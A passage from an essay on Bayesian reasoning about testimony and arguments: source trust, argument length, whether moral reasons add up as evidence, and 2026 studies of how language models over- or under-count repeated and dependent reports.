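Listeners can also judge how reliable a speaker is from what they say, as in the earlier calculation about the patient's brother. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studied this with short claims about everyday topics. In one, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a bad cough. One group rated how convincing each claim was before and after learning who had made it, and another group rated the speakers. People trusted speakers less after unexpected claims, and a claim had more effect when they trusted the speaker.

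Collins and colleagues contrast two models of how listeners respond to speakers they distrust. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, unreliable speakers only guess, so the most a distrustful listener can do is ignore them. The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow for speakers who are wrong more often than right, such as a used-car dealer who always recommends the worse car. If a listener starts with a credence of 0.5 and a speaker's claims are true only 30 per cent of the time, hearing a claim should lower the listener's credence in it to 0.3. A listener who sees a speaker this way will become less convinced the more the speaker says, and two political groups who see each other this way could move further apart with every exchange.

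A speaker who makes an unlikely claim can lose a listener's trust and then regain it when others agree. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.3 in a claim and 0.5 in the reliability of each of three independent speakers. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, where unreliable speakers assert or deny the claim at random, trust in the first speaker falls to 0.38 when she asserts it. It rises to 0.53 when the second speaker agrees and to 0.61 when the third does. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and recovery in people's judgments. Trust fell again when participants learned that the speakers had a shared background.

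### When length is evidence

A listener may be unable to follow an argument, or may not have time to read it. Its length can then be evidence, if people who are right give long arguments more often than people who are wrong. Suppose that 60 per cent of those defending true conclusions do so at length, and 30 per cent of those defending false ones. A long argument then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.67, even if the listener hasn't read a word. A short argument has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.7 and should lower it to 0.36. (Whether length should still matter to someone who has read the argument is a separate question.)

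There are reasons to expect such a difference. In the example of the ten considerations, a true conclusion has more considerations in its favour, so its defenders have more to report. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, people with a poor case are more likely to give up before finding enough arguments. Experts may also be able to say more about a subject and be right about it more often.

But a longer argument can also deserve less credence. If someone asks the doctor whether the patient wanted to know her diagnosis, "No, here is her signed form" is more reassuring than ten minutes of explanation. When the truth would be easy to show, a long defence suggests that the speaker had nothing simpler to offer. A listener therefore needs to know how length correlates with truth for that kind of argument, and a correlation found in one field may not hold in another.

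In an experiment published in 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested how the number of arguments in a message affects people's response to it. Students read a message proposing that undergraduates be required to pass a comprehensive examination in their final year. It contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Some students believed the change would come soon enough to affect them, and others believed it would not.

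| | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| The examination would not affect them | More agreement | More agreement |
| The examination would affect them | More agreement | Less agreement |

Petty and Cacioppo explain this by distinguishing two routes to persuasion. People think about the arguments when they care about an issue and rely on superficial cues when they don't. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online guide to the theory, lists the sheer number of arguments as one of these cues, along with the speaker's looks and the listener's mood. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the split into two routes and argue that people use both cues and arguments as evidence for a conclusion.

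Their view is closer to the Bayesian one. If longer cases are usually better, a student with no stake in the examination might reasonably save effort by counting arguments. In this experiment the researchers chose the number of arguments, so it was no guide to the truth, but the students couldn't have known that.

The students who thought about the arguments may also have been reasonable to find nine weak ones less convincing than three. A speaker who gives three weak arguments might have been in a hurry, but one who gives nine has evidently looked hard and still found nothing strong. The results fit both this explanation and Petty and Cacioppo's simpler one, which is that nine weak arguments give a critical reader more to object to.

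### When arguments cost almost nothing

A language model can write a long argument for either side of most questions in seconds, which makes length weaker evidence of truth. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people who are right and 30 per cent of people who are wrong argue at length. If half of each group starts using a language model that always produces a long argument, these figures rise to 80 and 65 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a long argument then falls from 2 to 1.23, and the credence it justifies falls from 0.67 to 0.55. If nine in ten use one, the credence falls to 0.51.

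Short arguments would become rarer, but their ratio would still be 0.4 / 0.7, because only people without a model would give them. This assumes that people who are right and people who are wrong are equally likely to use a model. If people with a poor case used one more often, a long argument could become evidence against its conclusion.

Demanding more arguments doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, in Felgenhauer and Schulte's example, that persuading the listener is worth £80 to the speaker and each attempt to find an argument costs a penny. The benefit is 8,000 times the cost, so the speaker would keep searching until they had found a thousand favourable arguments, and presenting them would give the listener no evidence.

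This calculation assumes that the supply of new, independent considerations never runs out. If only ten considerations bear on a question, a one-sided case can be easier to interpret when searching takes little effort, because the listener can assume that the speaker has found every favourable consideration and that the rest are unfavourable. Eight reasons then still give odds of 11 to 1, and five still give even odds. But a listener usually doesn't know how many considerations there are, or how many of a model's arguments restate others.

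When arguments are easy to produce, listeners can also correct for a one-sided case. Someone who receives five reasons to blame the doctor can ask a language model for the reasons on the other side, check which are true, and weigh the two sets together.

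## Whether moral reasons add up as evidence does

Using likelihood ratios to weigh the reasons for and against the doctor treats each reason as evidence. A nurse's report is clearly evidence, but many moral reasons seem to make an act wrong, rather than just indicate that it was wrong in the way a symptom indicates a disease.

Suppose the hospital's ethics committee investigates the case and condemns the doctor. Its judgment is evidence that the doctor acted wrongly, but withholding the diagnosis would have been just as wrong if the committee had never met. The patient's request for the truth, by contrast, may be part of what made withholding it wrong. Philosophers call a feature that counts against an act in this way a wrong-maker, and one that counts in its favour a right-maker.

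A listener who counts both the request and the committee's judgment may be counting the same thing twice. If the committee condemned the doctor because of the request, its judgment adds nothing for someone who already knows of the request and is sure how much it matters. The judgment can still help someone who is unsure how much the request matters, if the committee is good at judging such cases.

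### Reasons as evidence

One theory would allow Bayes' rule to apply to wrong-makers too. Kearns and Star argue in *Reasons as Evidence* (2009) that a fact is a reason to do something if and only if it is evidence that one ought to do it. In their example, a man's foot is stuck under the wheel of his car. His pain is a reason for a passing friend to help him and evidence that the friend ought to. The friend's promise to meet someone else in two minutes is a reason to leave and evidence that he ought to, but much weaker evidence.

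Kearns and Star argue that reasons are evidence about what people ought to do, because people often use them successfully to work that out, which would otherwise be miraculous. Their theory also explains why some reasons are stronger than others, since a stronger reason makes it more probable that one ought to act. On this theory, two reasons combine into a stronger one if together they make this more probable than either does alone.

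Nair (2021), in *“Adding Up” Reasons*, gives a Bayesian account in which the strength of a reason is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio for the conclusion "one ought to do this". Strengths then add whenever the reasons are conditionally independent. Nair's main example is a bridge with a $25 toll. A film worth seeing and a good restaurant are on the other side, but neither alone is worth the toll. Suppose the toll has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and the other two reasons have a ratio of 3 each. If the initial credence that one ought to cross is 0.5, the toll and the film together lower it to 0.43, and adding the restaurant raises it to 0.69.

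### Objections to the theory

The philosopher John Broome objects that some evidence is not a reason. If a reliable book says that people ought to eat cabbage, this is evidence that they ought to, but it doesn't explain why. Kearns and Star (2013), in *Weighing Reasons*, reply that the book's advice may help to make eating cabbage right because it is good evidence. If it doesn't, they argue, it is still a reason, but not one that makes the act right. They point out that even cabbage's healthiness doesn't ultimately make eating it right, since health presumably matters because it affects people's welfare.

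Broome's example is a problem for their definition of a reason, but not for the use of Bayes' rule. To judge whether the doctor acted wrongly, a listener needs the facts that make an act wrong to be evidence that it is wrong. It doesn't matter whether other facts are evidence too.

John Brunero's objection is more relevant because it describes a reason that seems not to be evidence. Someone choosing a Mother's Day present learns that their father would be happy with a particular gift. But whenever their father likes a gift, there is a weightier reason against buying it. His happiness seems to be a reason to buy the gift, yet learning of it makes it less probable that they ought to buy it.

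Kearns and Star reply that Dad's happiness may be no reason in this case, or that it may be evidence relative to what the buyer knows apart from Dad's record. They prefer a third reply, that it may raise the probability that one ought to buy the gift even given his record. That can't be right if the record has no exceptions, because a gift he likes would then never be the one to buy. The second reply is better, but a listener forming a credence should use everything they know, including the record. A fact can therefore count in favour of an act and still make it less probable, overall, that the act is right.

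Broome also points out that "you ought not to eat cabbage" differs from "it is not the case that you ought to eat cabbage". Evidence in a second book that the first one's experiments were flawed weakens the case for eating cabbage but gives no reason to avoid it. Kearns and Star accept the distinction and find similar cases among moral reasons. If Stephen is in pain but doesn't mind, his indifference weakens Daniel's reason to give him painkillers but isn't a reason to withhold them.

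The distinction matters whenever an act might be optional. Suppose a listener gives a credence of 0.3 to the claim that the doctor ought to have told the patient, 0.3 to the claim that the doctor ought not to have told her, and 0.4 to the claim that either choice was acceptable. Learning that a great deal depended on the choice might reduce the third credence to 0.1 and raise the other two to 0.45 each. The same fact would then support both opposing verdicts. The listener has to decide which claim is the conclusion before calculating anything. A speaker defending the doctor against a charge of wrongdoing needs to show only that silence was acceptable, not that it was a duty.

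### How probably wrong and how badly wrong

Broome's most general complaint is that Kearns and Star confuse how one finds out what one ought to do with what determines it. They answer that people weigh reasons when trying to find out what they ought to do. This is true, but a reason's effect on credence is still different from its moral importance.

Suppose the doctor had promised to return the patient's pen and didn't bother. A listener might be 95 per cent sure that this was wrong and only 80 per cent sure that withholding the diagnosis was wrong, but withholding the diagnosis would be far worse if it was wrong. If the listener is already almost certain that the doctor acted wrongly, another feature that makes the act wrong can hardly raise that credence, but it can greatly increase the blame the doctor deserves. A longer list of charges may therefore be worth giving even when it no longer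 affects whether the listener should believe the act was wrong.

One number can't represent both quantities. Nair describes an alternative by Itai Sher, who starts with the weights of reasons and derives from them a probability function and a utility function, which measures how much each outcome matters. Nair also shows why probability alone can't replace the relation between a reason and an act. If one fact is evidence for another, the second is always evidence for the first. But although a promise to help Callie move house is a reason to help her, helping her is not a reason to have promised. Kearns and Star avoid this problem because they treat the promise as evidence that one ought to help, not as evidence for the act of helping.

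### The additive fallacy

Many moral arguments assume that every reason has a fixed weight and that an act is right if the reasons for it together outweigh the reasons against it. Keeling notes in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that this requires reasons to be separable, meaning that the weight of each doesn't depend on which others are present.

James Rachels relied on this view when he compared two men who each want a child dead. Smith drowns the child, while Jones watches the child drown without helping. The cases are otherwise the same, and Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Shelly Kagan's objection that a difference can matter in some pairs of cases without mattering in all of them. Rachels's inference works only if each factor contributes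 separately and the act's moral status is the sum of those contributions. Kagan named this mistake in *The additive fallacy* (1988).

The doctor's case can illustrate the fallacy. Suppose a listener has these credences that the doctor acted wrongly:

| | The patient had asked for the truth | The patient had asked not to know |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor said nothing | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The doctor told her she was healthy | 0.95 | 0.10 |

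Learning that a doctor lied instead of saying nothing multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by nearly five if the patient had asked for the truth, but does not raise them if the patient had asked not to know. The likelihood ratio for the lie therefore depends on what the patient asked for, and a listener can't apply the ratio from one case to the other.

### Reasons that depend on context

Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, a view called holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives several of Dancy's examples. A promise to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if someone extracted the promise by force. A person's enjoyment of something is normally a reason to help them do it, but not if they enjoy humiliating people. A person's need for help is a stronger reason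 to help when nobody else is around.

For example, the fact that silence kept the patient calm would usually count in the doctor's favour. A listener might think it halves the odds of wrongdoing, which lowers a credence in wrongdoing from 0.5 to 0.33. But if the doctor wanted the patient calm so that she would join a drug trial that paid the doctor for each recruit, the same fact might double the odds and raise the credence to 0.67.

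Bayes' rule allows this, because ordinary evidence depends on context too. Prakken (2018), in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, gives the example that people who live in Denmark usually speak Danish, but English-speaking university employees who live there usually don't. Someone who infers from a person's address alone that the person speaks Danish is assuming that the person's job makes no difference. A Bayesian can drop that assumption and use a different likelihood for each context.

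Dancy also believes that reasons vary so much with context that no finite set of principles could describe how they vary. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that holism leads this far. If it did, a listener could still have coherent credences about every case, but experience with one case would help little in estimating the ratios for the next. Bayes' rule requires only coherence, so it can accommodate almost any pattern of moral judgment. Its compatibility with holism therefore doesn't show that it offers much guidance.

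### When two reasons are weaker than one

Philosophers use "accrual" for the way several reasons combine into one. Nair quotes several cases in which the combination is weaker than its parts. In one from Henry Prakken, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but a runner may find the two together less unpleasant than either alone, or even pleasant enough to be a reason to go. In another, from John Horty, two symptoms each suggest a different disease, and the same drug would treat both diseases. Together the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which that drug would be wrong.

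Nair's earlier article *How Do Reasons Accrue?* gives the example of John and Bill, who avoid each other. Someone wonders whether exactly one of them will come to a party. Suppose the chance that only John will come is 0.3, and the same for Bill, while the chance that both will come is 0.05 and that neither will is 0.35. The probability of exactly one guest is then 0.6. Learning only that John is coming raises it to 0.86, as does learning only that Bill is. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 4, so multiplying the two ratios would give a probability of 0.96, but the correct probability if both are coming is 0.

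The two facts are not conditionally independent. If exactly one man is coming and John is coming, Bill isn't. The example is therefore no problem for a Bayesian as long as the listener judges the two facts together. Prakken similarly concluded in a 2005 article that someone who combines several reasons should stop counting them individually.

Defenders of addition usually reply that heat and rain matter only because they make a run unpleasant, so the unpleasantness is the basic reason and the runner should count it once. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a similar view about value. He holds that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from what people value for its own sake. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that even holists can picture reasons as weights on a scale. According to the encyclopedia, Tucker's rule is that basic reasons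 add up if they don't overlap and the context stays fixed, at least when the options are fully specified.

This may be right about basic reasons, but speakers seldom give only those. "She lost the chance to put her affairs in order" and "her children never said goodbye" both matter because of what they meant for her and her family. A listener who hears both still has to work out how much the harms they describe overlap.

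### Why wrong-makers are rarely independent

Conditional independence is a natural assumption about witnesses who don't confer, because a theft causes each of them to report it. Wrong-makers are related to the verdict in the opposite direction, since they produce it. This makes a difference to the mathematics. If two features A and B are conditionally independent given the conclusion C and given its denial, then:

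P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A|C) − P(A|not-C)] × [P(B|C) − P(B|not-C)]

If each feature is more common among wrong acts, both brackets are positive, and so is the left-hand side. The features must therefore occur together more often than they would by chance. Witnesses' reports do occur together more often, because they have a common cause. But two features that make an act wrong may be unrelated, in which case they can't be conditionally independent.

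Suppose each of two features is present in half of all cases, independently of the other. An act has a 0.9 chance of being wrong if the features present are enough to condemn it, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. The credence that it was wrong should then be:

| What is enough to condemn the act | Neither feature known | One known to be present | Both present, by multiplying | Both present, correctly |
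|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Only both together | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Multiplying gives too much credence if either feature is enough and too little if both are necessary. A promise and a request might each be enough to oblige the doctor to speak, so mentioning both would add little. But a request may oblige the doctor only if the results were also certain, and then the two facts count for much more together than separately.

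Keeling shows that fixed weights have trouble with the same two patterns. In the model Keeling criticizes, a factor counts as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and one ought to act if the weighted sum is at least 0. If the act is right only when both factors are present, then w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁ must both be negative, which is impossible because they add up to 0. Requiring the sum to be more than 0 fixes this, but then the model can't represent cases where either factor is enough. A Bayesian listener avoids this problem because their starting odds can differ from case to case, but they still have to estimate how strong the evidence from the two factors is when combined.

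### One consideration or three

If a doctor told a dying patient that she was healthy, "it was dishonest", "it betrayed her trust" and "it denied her a choice" sound like three reasons to blame the doctor, but they could also be three descriptions of one lie. Maguire and Snedegar (2021), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, discuss reasons that are distinct but overlap, so that they don't contribute separately. In the encyclopedia's example, shooting someone would cause pain and would cause severe pain. Both are reasons not to shoot, but adding them would count the same pain twice.

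It is therefore not enough to show that the descriptions differ in meaning. The listener needs to know whether accepting one of them leaves the others with any effect on the verdict. A good way to find out is to change the story so that one description no longer applies:

| Changed story | Dishonest? | Betrays her trust? | Denies her a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor openly refuses to tell her the results | No | Yes | Yes |
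| A stand-in doctor, whom she has never trusted, tells the lie | Yes | No | Yes |
| Her doctor tells the lie, but a nurse has already told her the truth | Yes | Yes | No |

If the listener is just as sure that the stand-in acted wrongly, the betrayal of trust adds nothing to the dishonesty. If they are less sure that the lie was wrong when the patient already knew the truth, the loss of choice is a further consideration. Kagan's objection to Rachels applies here too, so the listener should repeat each comparison with other details changed, such as whether the patient had asked for the truth.

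Suppose dishonesty and betrayal of trust each have a likelihood ratio of 3 on their own, and denial of a choice has a ratio of 2. The listener thinks that a doctor who lies to a patient betrays her trust in 96 per cent of cases where the lie is wrong, and in 80 per cent of cases where it is not. After the dishonesty, the betrayal is therefore worth only 0.96 / 0.8, or 1.2. If the loss of choice keeps its full value, the results from a starting credence of 0.5 are:

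| How the listener counts the descriptions | Combined ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| As one consideration | 3 | 0.75 |
| As overlapping considerations | 3 × 1.2 × 2 = 7.2 | 0.88 |
| As three independent considerations | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | 0.95 |

The wording can also mislead. "Betrayed" already implies that the doctor did wrong, so a listener who would use the word only after deciding that the lie was wrong can't use it to reach that decision. It is better to test a neutral description, such as "she relied on the doctor to tell her".

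### Whether moral claims can have credences

All these calculations assign a probability to the claim that the doctor acted wrongly, which makes sense only if people can believe moral claims to some degree.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, a credence of 0.8 that the doctor acted wrongly is like a credence of 0.8 that a drug is safe. However, many realists think basic moral principles are true in every possible world if they are true at all. This brings back the problem of logical omniscience, since a perfectly rational listener would already be certain which principles are true. Garber's method offers the same solution as before. Kearns and Star likewise insist that there can be misleading evidence for something that is necessarily false.

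Realists must also explain where the likelihoods come from, since ethics has no record of past results like the one for drug trials. People have to rely on their judgments about particular cases, and two people who disagree about the doctor may disagree about those cases too.

Expressivists hold that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson defended early versions of this view. Kearns and Star repeat the common criticism that these versions leave no real difference between giving someone a reason and merely causing them to change their mind. Without that difference, it would make no sense to ask how far a moral argument ought to persuade anyone.

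Later expressivists have tried to restore the difference, and they need to explain credences, among other things. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that they can't do this with strength of disapproval alone, because moral judgments vary both in how certain a person is and in how serious they think the wrong would be. Someone can be sure that a small lie is slightly wrong and only half convinced that eating meat is gravely wrong. Andrew Sepielli has suggested that expressivists use two scales, one for how firmly a person favours blaming someone and another for how much blame they favour.

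An expressivist who accepts this still has to explain why the degrees of firmness should obey the laws of probability. The usual argument from bets is hard to apply here, because nobody can settle a bet on whether the doctor acted wrongly. But people act on their moral confidence, for instance when deciding whether to discipline a doctor, so they have some reason to keep it consistent.

Even someone who rejects moral credences can use Bayes' rule for much of the doctor's case. Whether the patient asked for the truth, whether the nurse's note is genuine and whether the doctor had read it are all factual questions. The dispute between realists and expressivists affects only the step from those facts to the verdict.

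## How language models count repeated evidence

The main experiments on how language models count repeated evidence are about factual reports, not moral arguments. They are relevant to questions such as whether the patient asked for the truth, but they don't show how a model would add up reasons to blame the doctor.

Five studies from 2026 test whether language models follow the rule that copies add nothing and partly overlapping reports add a little.

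### Three reprints of one report

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four language models to act as fact-checkers. Two were small models that can run on an ordinary computer (Llama 3.2 and phi4), and two were larger models from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The claims were about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports they were given. One claim, for example, was that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Each report consisted of an invented outlet's name and a sentence stating the claim.

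The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1 per cent.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The same three, with a note that they have one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
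| The same three, with a table listing their source | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three differently worded reports | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same three, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

When given three identical reports instead of one, phi4 accepted 90% of false claims, up from 21%. The model changed its answer to "true" for 55 of the 80 claims and to "false" for none.

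These figures are shares of claims, not credences. If phi4 was already close to answering "true" for most of the claims, a small increase in credence could have changed many answers. But when phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68 per cent of the claims after one report and for only 4 per cent after three copies.

The clearest test is the note saying that all three outlets reprinted one wire story, because without it a reader might think that each outlet had checked the story. A reader who knows about the shared source should be about as confident as after a single report. With the note, phi4 still accepted 0.82 of the claims, compared with 0.21 after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It accepted 0.64 of the claims after one report but none after three reports with the note, as if learning that a story has one source were evidence against it. With the note,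 it also rejected every true claim about an invented person.

### Outlets, wording and notes

Llama 3.2 accepted no claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so the number of outlets seems to have affected its answers more than the number of reports. Both affected phi4's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording, accepting every claim after three differently worded reports but only 76% after three identical ones. This makes sense if different wording suggests separate reporting, but rewritten versions of a single press release would have the same effect.

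Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded only to the note that weakened the evidence. A false note that three identical reports were independent did not significantly change its acceptance, which was 0.69. A note that differently worded reports were rewrites of one story reduced it from 1.00 to 0.36. Attributing the identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance to 0.55 for phi4 and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because rival organisations seldom publish the same sentence.

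More copies sometimes had less effect. Phi4 accepted 50% of the claims after ten copies, fewer than after three. Some of its answers ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding those raises the figure only to 61%. Prompt length does not explain the drop, because phi4 accepted 93% when the prompt contained three copies mixed with seven unrelated reports. Metales and colleagues do not identify the cause.

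### What a second and third report are worth

Exact copies are a simple case because they should not raise credence at all. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested models on reports that only partly overlap, using a design that allows the correct credence to be calculated.

Their program first chooses the answer to a yes-or-no question. Two sources then each form a view, which is correct with probability *a*. Three reporters pass on each source's view, and each gets it wrong with probability *e*. If *k* reporters from one source all say "yes", the probabilities of this are:

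- if the answer is yes: a(1 − e)ᵏ + (1 − a)eᵏ
- if the answer is no: (1 − a)(1 − e)ᵏ + aeᵏ

The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. Shao and colleagues chose *a* and *e* so that any single report is correct 65 per cent of the time. They varied the dependence, which is how strongly correctness is correlated between two reporters who share a source. At a dependence of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199. The ratio is 1.86 for one report, 2.57 for two agreeing reports and 2.87 for three.

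On the log-odds scale, the second report is worth 0.53 of an independent report and the third only 0.18. The table gives these values for each level of dependence, and the credence that three agreeing reports justify from a starting credence of 0.5:

| Dependence | Value of second report | Value of third report | Credence after all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
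| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

The models received six reports, three from each source, along with *a*, *e*, the dependence and the starting probability. They had to give the probability that the answer was yes. The researchers compared this probability with the exact posterior, the credence that Bayes' rule gives for the same information.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact posterior in nearly all of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted, giving three agreeing reports the weight of 2.9 independent reports at full dependence, where they are worth only one. Two older open models did worse, with weights of 3.4 for Qwen2.5 and 5.5 for Gemma 3. GPT-6 Luna under-counted and often just repeated the starting probability. At a dependence of 0.3, it gave three agreeing reports a weight of about 0.7, when the correct weight was 1.7.

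### Why "count each source once" can do harm

A common remedy for over-counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This rule is right when reports from the same source are fully dependent, but if they are any less dependent, it discards evidence.

Suppose three reporters label their reports with the same source but make their mistakes independently. If all three say "yes", credence should rise from 0.5 to 0.86, but a rule that counts only the first report from each source raises it to just 0.65. The rule can also move credence in the wrong direction. If the first reporter says "no" and the other two say "yes", the "no" cancels one "yes" and credence should be 0.65, but the rule lowers it to 0.35. Following the majority within each source would avoid this reversal, and it cuts the rule's average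 error by more than half when the reports are independent.

The researchers measured each model's error as the average squared distance between its answer and the exact posterior. The instruction changed this error as follows:

| Model | Answers without the instruction | Change in error at dependence 0 | Change in error at dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost exact | +0.044 | None |
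| GPT-6.1 Sol | Almost exact | +0.044 | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Over-counted | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stayed near the starting probability | −0.014 | No reliable change |

For a model that was almost exact before, an increase of 0.044 means that a typical answer is now wrong by about 21 percentage points. Opus and Sol became this much less accurate because they followed the instruction perfectly. Haiku also followed it closely, and its accuracy rose or fell depending on whether its own over-counting caused more error than the rule did by discarding evidence. Luna improved at a dependence of 0, although only 165 of its 744 answers matched the rule's, and nearly all of those matches were in cases where the rule left the starting probability unchanged. The instruction only moved Luna's answers away from the starting probability, in roughly the right direction.

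We therefore shouldn't judge such an instruction by how closely a model follows it. A milder note stated that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. This note never increased any of these four models' average error by more than 0.0002, but at full dependence it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did.

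The researchers told Opus and Sol exactly how dependent the reports were, which real readers don't know. In a smaller exploratory test, the prompt described the dependence only in words. Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 at a dependence of 0.3, close to the correct 1.70. This suggests that Opus's good results did not come only from putting numbers into a formula.

### Recognising a common source without using it

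Outside such experiments, a model usually has to work out that two reports share a source, and then allow for the overlap. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested these two steps separately with medical papers. One of the test claims was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model first saw the main report of the STRIVE trial. The researchers then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

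When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two additions came from an independent trial, it answered correctly 10 times out of 10. In separate conversations, they asked it to assess the claim using all the papers and to state whether the evidence included independent corroboration. It wrongly counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration 5 times out of 5. It did the same with two other drug topics, making 15 errors in 15 attempts. It never made this mistake in 45 control attempts, where the researchers added either an exact repeat or nothing.

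The later analysis may still deserve some weight, since a second paper on a trial can contain new details. GPT-5.5's mistake was miscounting the trials, and the study doesn't establish how much this inflated its confidence in the claim. The 15 attempts also cover only three topics, because the researchers asked each question five times.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran a much larger test of the same two steps, with 500 fictional scenarios and 13 models. In each scenario, messages supported one of two possible answers. The researchers first repeated a message, then had a second speaker pass on the same evidence, and finally gave the second speaker separate evidence. The table shows how far each change shifted the model's choices, in percentage points, on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios:

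| Model | Correctly identified where messages came from | Repeating a message | Second speaker, same evidence | Second speaker, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal pattern, responding strongly to separate evidence and hardly at all to repetition. Opus 4.7 gave repetition some weight even though it could nearly always identify the source. Repetition shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices in the opposite direction from separate evidence, which is also an error because a repeated message should have no effect.

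These results depend on the design. In another part of the same study, whether the reports shared a source shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. Sol followed the sources' track records almost completely, which may have been reasonable, because some sources had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and others in only four, no better than guessing between two answers. The researchers also recorded choices instead of probabilities, and a model can become more confident in an answer without changing its choice.

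People, too, often notice that two reports are dependent but fail to adjust for it. A reminder can help models. Krishna and colleagues grouped the papers by trial and told the models to combine evidence trial by trial. On two further topics, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from 4 in 5 attempts to none, and the model still gave the independent trial full credit. But two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, made the error every time even with the grouping. Zhang and colleagues gave the small Qwen3.5-9B a list of sources and found that adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of separate evidence on the model from 36 to 58 points.

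Models can recognise other problems besides shared sources and still fail to act on them. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve openly available models logic puzzles, each with a proposed solution that broke the rules. When asked only to check the solution, with room to show their working, most models rejected it more than 90 per cent of the time. When asked to solve the puzzle, they adopted between 93 and 100 per cent of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty solution when solving the puzzles, although it had rejected all of them when checking.

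### A discount that has nothing to do with overlap

A model can also give a second report less weight than the first without having noticed any dependence. Kawada and Kellis tested this with arithmetic problems, where a user or a software tool proposed an answer. They describe the model's response with a formula that, for two competing answers, amounts to:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + shift from the message

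Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1, because new evidence adds to what the listener already had. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and each of two independent messages should shift the log-odds by 2. A model that starts at log-odds of 0 reaches 2 after the first message and 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3 after the second, when it should reach 4. The second message seems to add only half as much as the first, even though the two are independent, because the model has halved the weight of everything that came before it.

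In the experiments, a second message that agreed with the first added 39 to 71 per cent less than the first. Later messages counted for more than earlier ones, although the order of independent evidence shouldn't matter. The models largely discounted an identical repeat, more than the formula predicts, so they distinguished a copy from a new message to some extent. A researcher who tested only overlapping reports could mistake the general discount on a second agreeing message for good judgment.

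Kawada and Kellis also found that models more readily adopt a wrong answer they were already inclined to give. This matters when the adviser is another model with similar training, because the two may agree only because of that similarity.

### Removing copies before the model sees them

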